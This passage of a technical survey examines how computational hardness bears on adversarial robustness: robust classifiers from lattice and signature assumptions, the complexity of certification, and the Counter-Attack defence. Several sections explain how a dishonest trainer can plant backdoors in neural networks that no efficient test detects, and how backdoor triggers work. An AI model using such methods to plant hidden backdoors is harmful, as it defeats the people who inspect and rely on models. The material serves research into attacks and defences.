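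The task is therefore hard to learn robustly, but that doesn't make its classifiers hard to attack. A fast robust classifier exists, but nobody can find it from examples. The classifiers that people can find fail against random noise, so an attacker doesn't need to search for a perturbation. Degwekar and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that requires an efficient attack against every efficiently learned classifier, because misclassified inputs that nobody can find would not be a concern.

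With noise of up to q/10 per coordinate, the trapdoor no longer helps. Degwekar and colleagues show that no efficient robust classifier then exists, under the stronger assumption that LWE remains hard after unlimited preprocessing of A. This is an average-case counterpart of the earlier results on CVP with preprocessing.

Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn had constructed a task of this kind in 2018, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. Each input starts with a bit that reveals the label. The rest is a string that is truly random for one label and only looks random for the other. Once an attacker overwrites the first bit, the learner has to tell the two kinds of string apart, which requires a trapdoor. Degwekar and colleagues point out that even with the trapdoor, the known fast classifier for this task withstands only a constant number of changed bits, however long the input is.

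They also prove a converse. If a task has a fast robust classifier but learning one is hard in their sense, the task yields a one-way function. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification yielded one, so they suggest that when a natural task has a fast robust classifier, a fast way to learn one probably exists and researchers haven't found it yet. However, their definition of hardness weakens this argument because it requires a single attack that defeats all efficient learners. They don't know whether tasks that need a different attack for each classifier would also yield one-way functions.

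### Classifiers that only an unlimited attacker can fool

Hardness can protect a classifier only if perturbations that fool it exist but are too hard to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved this is possible. Their construction uses digital signatures instead of lattices. A signature is a short string that the owner of a secret signing key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message.

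The construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool. Each input to the new classifier consists of the original data, a signature of the data, and the public key, encoded with an error-correcting code. Every input has its own pair of keys. The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it passes the data to the old classifier. Otherwise it reports tampering, which counts as a failed attack.

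Suppose changing 20 bits of the data fools the old classifier, signatures have 400 bits, and the code can correct 1,000 wrong bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power can change the 20 bits and try every possible signature until one is valid, changing at most 420 bits in total. An efficient attacker can't forge the signature, and can't replace the public key either, because the classifier still decodes the original key after 1,000 or fewer changes. The minimum perturbation is therefore at most 420 bits, yet an efficient attacker who may change 1,000 bits has practically no chance of finding any perturbation that works. The only exceptions are inputs that the old classifier already gets wrong.

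The signature only stops people from altering an input that someone else has signed. The old classifier is as easy to fool as before, and anyone can generate a new pair of keys and sign data they choose. A spammer who writes the whole message would therefore face only the old classifier.

Garg and colleagues also give a version in which the classifier must always output a label. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, those with label 0 carry many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, because spoiling every copy would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but the attacker would have to forge it. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, while an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds on half of all inputs, which reduces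 the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for any task whose inputs an efficient program can generate, this kind of protection requires problems in NP that are hard on average. Suppose that 50% of inputs have an adversarial perturbation within the budget, but efficient attackers find one for at most 10% of inputs. Anyone can then generate problem instances by training the classifier, drawing a test input, and writing the statement "some change within the budget gives this input a wrong label" as a logical formula. Half of these formulas have a solution, but efficient algorithms find one for at most 10% of all the formulas.

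A larger puzzle can combine 1,000 such formulas and ask for solutions to at least 300 of them. About 500 have solutions, so the larger puzzle is almost always solvable. An efficient algorithm that nearly always solved it would also solve more than a tenth of the single formulas, which is impossible. Asking for solutions to many such puzzles at once makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

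The NP-hardness of finding minimum perturbations for ReLU networks can't establish this kind of protection by itself, since nobody has derived average-case hardness from P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this protection.

### Compressing whole numbers with a random matrix

Lattice assumptions also apply to random projections, which some machine-learning models use as a component. A matrix of random Gaussian numbers with m rows and n columns, with m now smaller than n, compresses n numbers into m. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, it nearly preserves the distances, up to a common scale, between any moderate number of points chosen before the matrix is drawn. The guarantee doesn't cover points chosen by someone who has seen the matrix, because they can use linear algebra to find a nonzero change that the matrix maps exactly to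 zero. Adding a large multiple of this change to an input produces a distant input with the same output.

This attack no longer works if every coordinate of the change has to be a whole number between −B and B. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, study how strongly the matrix can shrink such a change. The table compares the length of the output with its typical length for an input change of the same size, leaving out constants and logarithms:

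| | Formula | With n = 1,000, m = 100, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ratio that exists | (2B + 1)^(−n/m) | 0.00002 |
| Smallest ratio that known fast algorithms reach | √(m/n)/B | 0.3 |
| Ratio well below which the search is hard, if worst-case lattice problems are | 1/(B√n) | 0.03 |

Between 0.03 and 0.3, the evidence for hardness is weaker. In most of this range, the solutions have an "overlap gap", meaning that the solutions in a large enough group can't all be at certain intermediate angles to one another. This rules out certain algorithms whose output changes little when the matrix changes slightly, but not all fast algorithms. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, offer the same kind of evidence that it is hard to find two sets of weights that make a simple network output the same labels. They note that systems of linear equations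 are an exception, since Gaussian elimination solves them quickly even though their solutions are also scattered.

### Planted backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a model that lets small changes to the input alter the output, and that no efficient test can detect it. If users can only query the model, this requires only one-way functions. The paper also gives two constructions that are undetectable even to users who can see the weights, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer. One of them relies on continuous LWE, a real-valued variant of LWE that is as hard as worst-case lattice problems.

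An undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily give its owner an advantage. In the construction from continuous LWE, an efficient attacker without the backdoor can do better than its owner, according to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their own construction, from July 2026, guarantees an advantage, but for a different kind of attack. It concerns collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. The model has to meet three conditions:

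1. The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input, and training leaves it unchanged.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by very large factors.
3. The inputs consist of whole numbers from a bounded range.

Because of the second condition, two inputs with nearly equal outputs must be close together after the first layer. The difference between the inputs is then a vector of small whole numbers that the random matrix maps close to zero, and such vectors are hard to find if worst-case lattice problems are hard.

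The theorem states that any efficient training method for such models can be modified to also give the trainer a secret vector z of +1s and −1s. Adding z to any input barely changes the output. Without z, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The trainer could also reveal z later to prove that they trained the model.

The total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored model is Õ(√(m/n)), where the Õ notation omits logarithmic factors. This distance limits how much better than guessing any test can do, even one with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1.

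Summing the squares of the matrix entries is a simple test that comes close to that limit. The sum averages about a million in the honest model and about 100 less in the backdoored one, but it varies by about 1,400 from one honest matrix to the next, so the test is only slightly better than guessing. Cryptographers usually require a test's advantage to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, and this backdoor doesn't meet that standard.

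Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of the backdoor by comparing two distances between outputs. They divide the smallest distance that an efficient attacker can reach by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. The strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example with n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000. The later layers use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Each such layer can increase β by a factor of 100. With ten layers β can reach 10²⁰, which still leaves a strength of about 10⁷.

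The experiments used sizes for which the theorem guarantees little. For Fashion-MNIST, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a model whose first layer compresses 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. At this size, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 while √(nm) is about 450, so the formula gives a strength below 1. The model was still useful, since a linear classifier on its outputs was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. With some settings, the outputs for an image and its backdoored version were orders of magnitude closer than the outputs for two different images of the same kind of clothing.

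They also planted vectors in single matrices with 100 columns and compared them with the best vectors that three simple algorithms found:

| Rows | Size of the output for the planted vector | Smallest output the algorithms found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted vectors were hundreds of millions of times better, but also much stronger than the theorem allows. A matrix of this size generated without planting almost never has such a vector, so a search with unlimited computing power could detect the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but they have no proof. In separate experiments with up to 50 columns, the LLL algorithm recovered the planted vector when it was too strong.

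### What ordinary models lack

The collisions in this theorem are the reverse of evasion. Adding z changes every number in the input, for a total change of length √n, but barely changes the output. The theorem gives no lower bound on the minimum perturbation, so small changes may still easily fool a model that meets all three conditions. Collisions matter for systems that compare outputs, such as one that decides whether two photographs show the same person.

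Ordinary image classifiers meet the third condition, because pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but they usually fail the other two. Training normally adjusts the first layer, and in many image models that layer consists of small filters instead of one large compressing matrix. Ordinary ReLU units turn negative numbers into zero, so a later layer can give the same output for quite different inputs. A classifier also ends with one score per label, and a layer that reduces 256 numbers to ten maps some changes exactly to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by training a model that outputs a long vector instead of label scores. In an ordinary classifier, collisions can arise after the first layer, and an attacker may be able to find them without solving a hard lattice problem.

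## Whether hardness hinders the attacker or the defender

If finding a perturbation that flips a classifier's label is hard, proving that none exists is also hard. The NP-hardness of optimal attacks therefore hinders both the attacker and a defender who wants an exact certificate of robustness. Choosing parameters that make a classifier robust can be even harder in the worst case.

### One perturbation against all of them

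For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r, the attacker hopes that this statement is true:

there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The defender wants a proof of the opposite:

for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, f(x + δ) = f(x)

An attacker needs to find only one small perturbation δ that changes the classifier's output (∃), and can check a candidate by running the classifier once. A defender has to prove that all small perturbations leave the output unchanged (∀), which can't be done by testing them one at a time because there are far too many.

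Each statement is true exactly when the other is false, so the earlier reductions from 3SAT apply to both. The attack question is NP-complete, and the certification question is coNP-complete.

Exact certification can't be easy if exact attacks are hard, because a fast exact certifier could also serve as a fast attack. In the ℓ∞ norm, the inputs within the radius form a box. The attacker cuts the box in half along one pixel and uses the certifier to check whether the label is constant in the first half. If it is, the attacker continues with the second half, and otherwise with the first. For a digit image with 784 pixels, ten cuts per pixel take 7,840 calls to the certifier and shrink the box to about a thousandth of its width in every direction.

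An attacker whose search runs out of time can try another input, but a defender in the same position has no guarantee for the input being checked, even though the classifier may well be robust there.

Hardness hinders the attacker for some classifiers but not others. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) contrasts two results. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found settings in which polynomial-time attackers are as strong as attackers with unlimited computing power. But only attackers with unlimited computing power succeed against the signature-based classifiers of Garg and colleagues.

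### Certificates that accept loose bounds

Exact certification is hard because the certifier has to settle every case. An incomplete certifier may answer "don't know". It computes a lower bound on the score that supports the current label and certifies the input if this bound is positive. As Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, such a certifier never certifies an input whose label an attacker can flip, but a loose bound makes it miss robust inputs.

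Interval bounds are the simplest version. They pass a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For example, take a network with the score

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

whose label depends on whether the score is positive. At the input (2, 1), the score is 3 − 1 = 2. While both units are on, the score equals 2x₂, so the attacker has to lower x₂ from 1 to 0, and the minimum ℓ∞ perturbation is 1.

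| Radius | First unit | Second unit | Interval bound on the score | True lowest score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | robust |
| 0.6 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 0 to 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | don't know |

The interval bound subtracts the largest value of the second unit from the smallest value of the first. These values can't occur together, because one requires a small x₁ and the other a large x₁. Because the interval bound ignores this, it certifies only radii below 0.5 here, half the true minimum perturbation, but computing it takes only about as much work as running the network twice. Linear bounds keep track of x₁ and certify radius 0.6, where they show that the score is at least 0.7.

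Maleki and colleagues combined two incomplete certifiers on a network for MNIST digits, where at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A fast method certified 14% and a slower one 22%. Running the fast method first and the slower one only on the remaining inputs certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slower method alone. The combination certified more inputs than either method alone because the slower one often failed to converge. Another 12% of inputs may or may not be robust.

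Unless P = NP, every fast certifier must be extremely loose on some networks. Otherwise it would approximate the minimum perturbation of every ReLU network, which the earlier reduction from 3SAT rules out even to within an exponentially large factor. But defenders choose their own networks and can train one for which a particular certifier gives tight bounds. Maleki and colleagues note, however, that such a network may do poorly with another certifier.

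### Choosing robust parameters

A defender who trains a classifier needs parameters θ (the weights and biases) that make it robust:

there is a θ such that for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, f_θ(x + δ) = f_θ(x)

Questions of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. They ask whether there is a string of polynomial length such that, for every second string of polynomial length, a polynomial-time check succeeds. In the class Π₂ᵖ, "for all" comes before "there is". These two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first, and further alternations of "for all" and "there is" give higher levels.

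Checking a proposed θ is hard because it requires certifying the network. Even someone who could solve every NP problem instantly would still have to search for θ. Most theorists believe the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different, although they would all collapse into P if P = NP.

Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, while choosing parameters that make it robust is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input. They assume inputs have a fixed number of digits, as digital images do. Two ReLU units can then act as an exact on–off switch, because no input falls on the slope between off and on.

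The proof for attacks uses the same starting input and radius as the earlier reduction from 3SAT, and the network assigns label 1 to any other input whose rounded coordinates satisfy the formula. The proof of the second theorem turns some of the formula's variables into parameters and leaves the others as inputs. The starting input has label 0 whatever the parameters are, so the network is robust there exactly when the chosen parameters leave the attacker no way to satisfy the formula.

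Suppose the trainer chooses p, the attacker chooses a and b, and the clauses are "p or a", "not p or b" and "not p or not b", shortened to two literals each. If p is false, the attacker satisfies all three by making a true. If p is true, the last two clauses require b to be both true and false, so no attack works. The trainer should therefore make p true. Without the third clause, the attacker could win against either choice. When both sides have many variables, deciding whether the trainer has a winning choice is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

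The theorem's hard instances differ from ordinary training because the trainer can set only certain parameters, each to 0 or 1, and the rest of the network is fixed. A trainer who controlled every weight could set them all to zero, which gives a constant and therefore perfectly robust classifier. Such a classifier is too inaccurate to be useful in practice, but the theorem has no accuracy requirement. The printed definition also mistakenly requires only that the classifier be robust if its parameters are allowed, so any forbidden parameters satisfy it. The proof correctly requires both that the parameters be allowed and that the classifier be robust.

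### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the order of difficulty between attacker and defender. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and runs an exact attack on every input. If some perturbation of size at most ε changes the label, Counter-Attack flags the input for a person or a slower model to handle.

Counter-Attack works because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes x into x′ within distance ε and the label flips, then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label. Counter-Attack therefore flags x′, so no attacker can get a wrong label past it with a change of size ε or less.

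For example, if the label depends on whether a single number is positive and ε is 1, Counter-Attack flags everything between −1 and 1. An attacker who starts from 2 has to go past −1, a distance of 3 instead of 2. But Counter-Attack also flags an unaltered input of 0.5.

An attacker with a budget larger than ε needs an input with the wrong label whose neighbours within ε all have that label. This is again a "there is … for all" question, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In their proof, each coordinate between 0 and 1 stores two bits. The first bit records which half of the range the coordinate is in, and the second records which half of that half. The attacker can fix the first bit by moving the coordinate to 0 or 1. The defence then searches a radius slightly larger than ¼, where the second bit can take either value. The attacker's first bits must therefore work for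 every combination of second bits.

Running Counter-Attack is NP-hard and fooling it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The gap can't be wider than one level of the polynomial hierarchy, because an attacker can always guess a perturbation and then run the defended classifier. Both results describe the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

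The defence takes a lot of computation because it runs an exact attack on every input. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small networks, the exact solver had up to two hours per image in the main runs and still did not prove the minimum perturbation for some images. Counter-Attack only has to determine whether the minimum exceeds ε, which can take less time. A heuristic attack would be faster still but would miss some vulnerable inputs. An incomplete certifier would catch them all but would also flag more inputs that are actually robust.

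Counter-Attack also needs a classifier that is already fairly robust, or it will flag almost everything. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) had described a similar detector that searches only half as far, rejecting an input if a change of size ε/2 can flip its label. Suppose the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x, and the attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both x and x′, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the detector accepts x′, then x′ has the same label as the midpoint, and the attack fails.

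However, the detector's accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. One classifier that Tramèr cites had correct labels, certified at a radius of 4/255, for 39% of CIFAR-10 images. A detector that accepts only certified inputs would withstand changes of up to 8/255 on those images, but would correctly label only 39% of unaltered ones.

### Backdoor triggers and faulty weights

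Wurm generalises the link between quantifiers and difficulty. A ReLU unit y = max(0, u) satisfies "either u ≥ 0 and y = u, or u < 0 and y = 0". Joining these statements, one per unit, gives a formula that describes the whole network and whose length is proportional to the network's size. A question about the network puts quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") in front of this formula. Sontag proved in 1985 that, for formulas built from addition and comparison, the pattern of quantifiers determines the level of the polynomial hierarchy. A question about a ReLU network therefore lies at or below the level given by its quantifier pattern, provided the quantifiers range over inputs and not weights.

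| Question about a ReLU network | Pattern | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can some change flip the label at x? | ∃ change | NP-complete |
| Is the label at x safe from every change? | ∀ changes | coNP-complete |
| Does some patch force a target label on every image? | ∃ patch ∀ images | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for patches from a finite alphabet |
| Can an attacker flip the label of every input? | ∀ inputs ∃ change | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |
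| Can faulty weights cause an unsafe output? | ∃ weights ∃ input | ∃ℝ-complete |

The third row concerns backdoor triggers. A trigger is a small patch that makes a network output the attacker's chosen label for any image that carries it. Wurm's proof again uses a formula, with its variables split between the patch pixels and the rest of the image. The network outputs the attacker's chosen label when the formula is not satisfied. In the earlier three-clause example, if p is a patch pixel, p = 1 is a trigger because no values of a and b then satisfy all the clauses.

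This hardness hinders the defender. Whoever planted the trigger knows it, but someone inspecting the network has to search for it and then certify that it works on every image. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method that makes polynomially many calls to an exact certifier can decide every case. Cryptographers have a stronger result, that some backdoors can be planted so that no efficient test can detect them.

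Wurm's proof requires each patch pixel to take its value from a finite list. If a pixel can take any value, it can be set to ½, which makes both "p" and "not p" false. For example, the formula "p or not p" is true for p = 0 and p = 1, so neither value is a trigger. But at p = ½, the network evaluates the formula as false and gives every image the target label. Wurm suggests that this may explain why detectors that search over continuous pixel values sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Whether the continuous problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard is open.

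Certifying a network against faults in its weights is, as far as anyone knows, a problem outside the polynomial hierarchy. A flipped memory bit or imprecise analog hardware can change a weight, so the certifier has to treat the weights as unknowns. Because weights multiply the values that pass through the network, the resulting conditions contain products of unknowns. Deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution is called the existential theory of the reals, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to it. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger.

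For example, suppose a network has the constant input 1, two uncertain weights p and q, and the outputs p, q and pq. Suppose also that the outputs are unsafe when pq = 1 and q = 2p. The only positive solution is p = 1/√2 and q = √2. Neither number has a finite decimal expansion, so nobody can write out all the digits of this fault as a witness.

Wurm proves that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLU units, which are easy to verify when the weights are known. The hardness remains even when each weight can vary only slightly. But if the weights can take only finitely many stored values, the problem is in NP, since the faulty weights and an on–off pattern form a witness.

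### Whether the ranking predicts who wins

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. One could object that attack and defence are both intractable in the worst case, so ranking them doesn't show which is harder on the networks people actually train. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their theorems concern the worst case, and say average-case proofs are very hard to obtain.

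They reply with an analogy to logic, where problems of the form "there is … for all …" are much harder in practice than plain satisfiability problems, as the theory suggests. They conjecture that the same holds for neural networks, since networks can learn functions as complex as logical formulas and a robust network has to withstand every perturbation.

The evidence from neural networks doesn't fit this analogy well. Heuristic attacks come close to the minimum perturbation on small networks, even though finding it is NP-hard. Similarly, Wurm notes that fitting a ReLU network to data is ∃ℝ-complete, yet people routinely train such networks.

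Tramèr points out that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images. The difficulty is with new images, which suggests a lack of data more than of computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computing power is available. Tramèr adds that human vision is presumably robust to small changes, so some efficient process must be able to achieve this on natural images.

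Weak testing explains many of the broken defences more directly. Tramèr proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a slow classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given an input that the detector rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 for one that it accepts and uses that input's label. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks for which the best known figure was 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them.

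Attackers have other advantages. Marro and Lombardi mention that an attacker can study the finished classifier and concentrate on one input, whereas the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) adds that academic researchers can often demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, while a defence may require changes to hardware or production systems that are hard for them to build and maintain.
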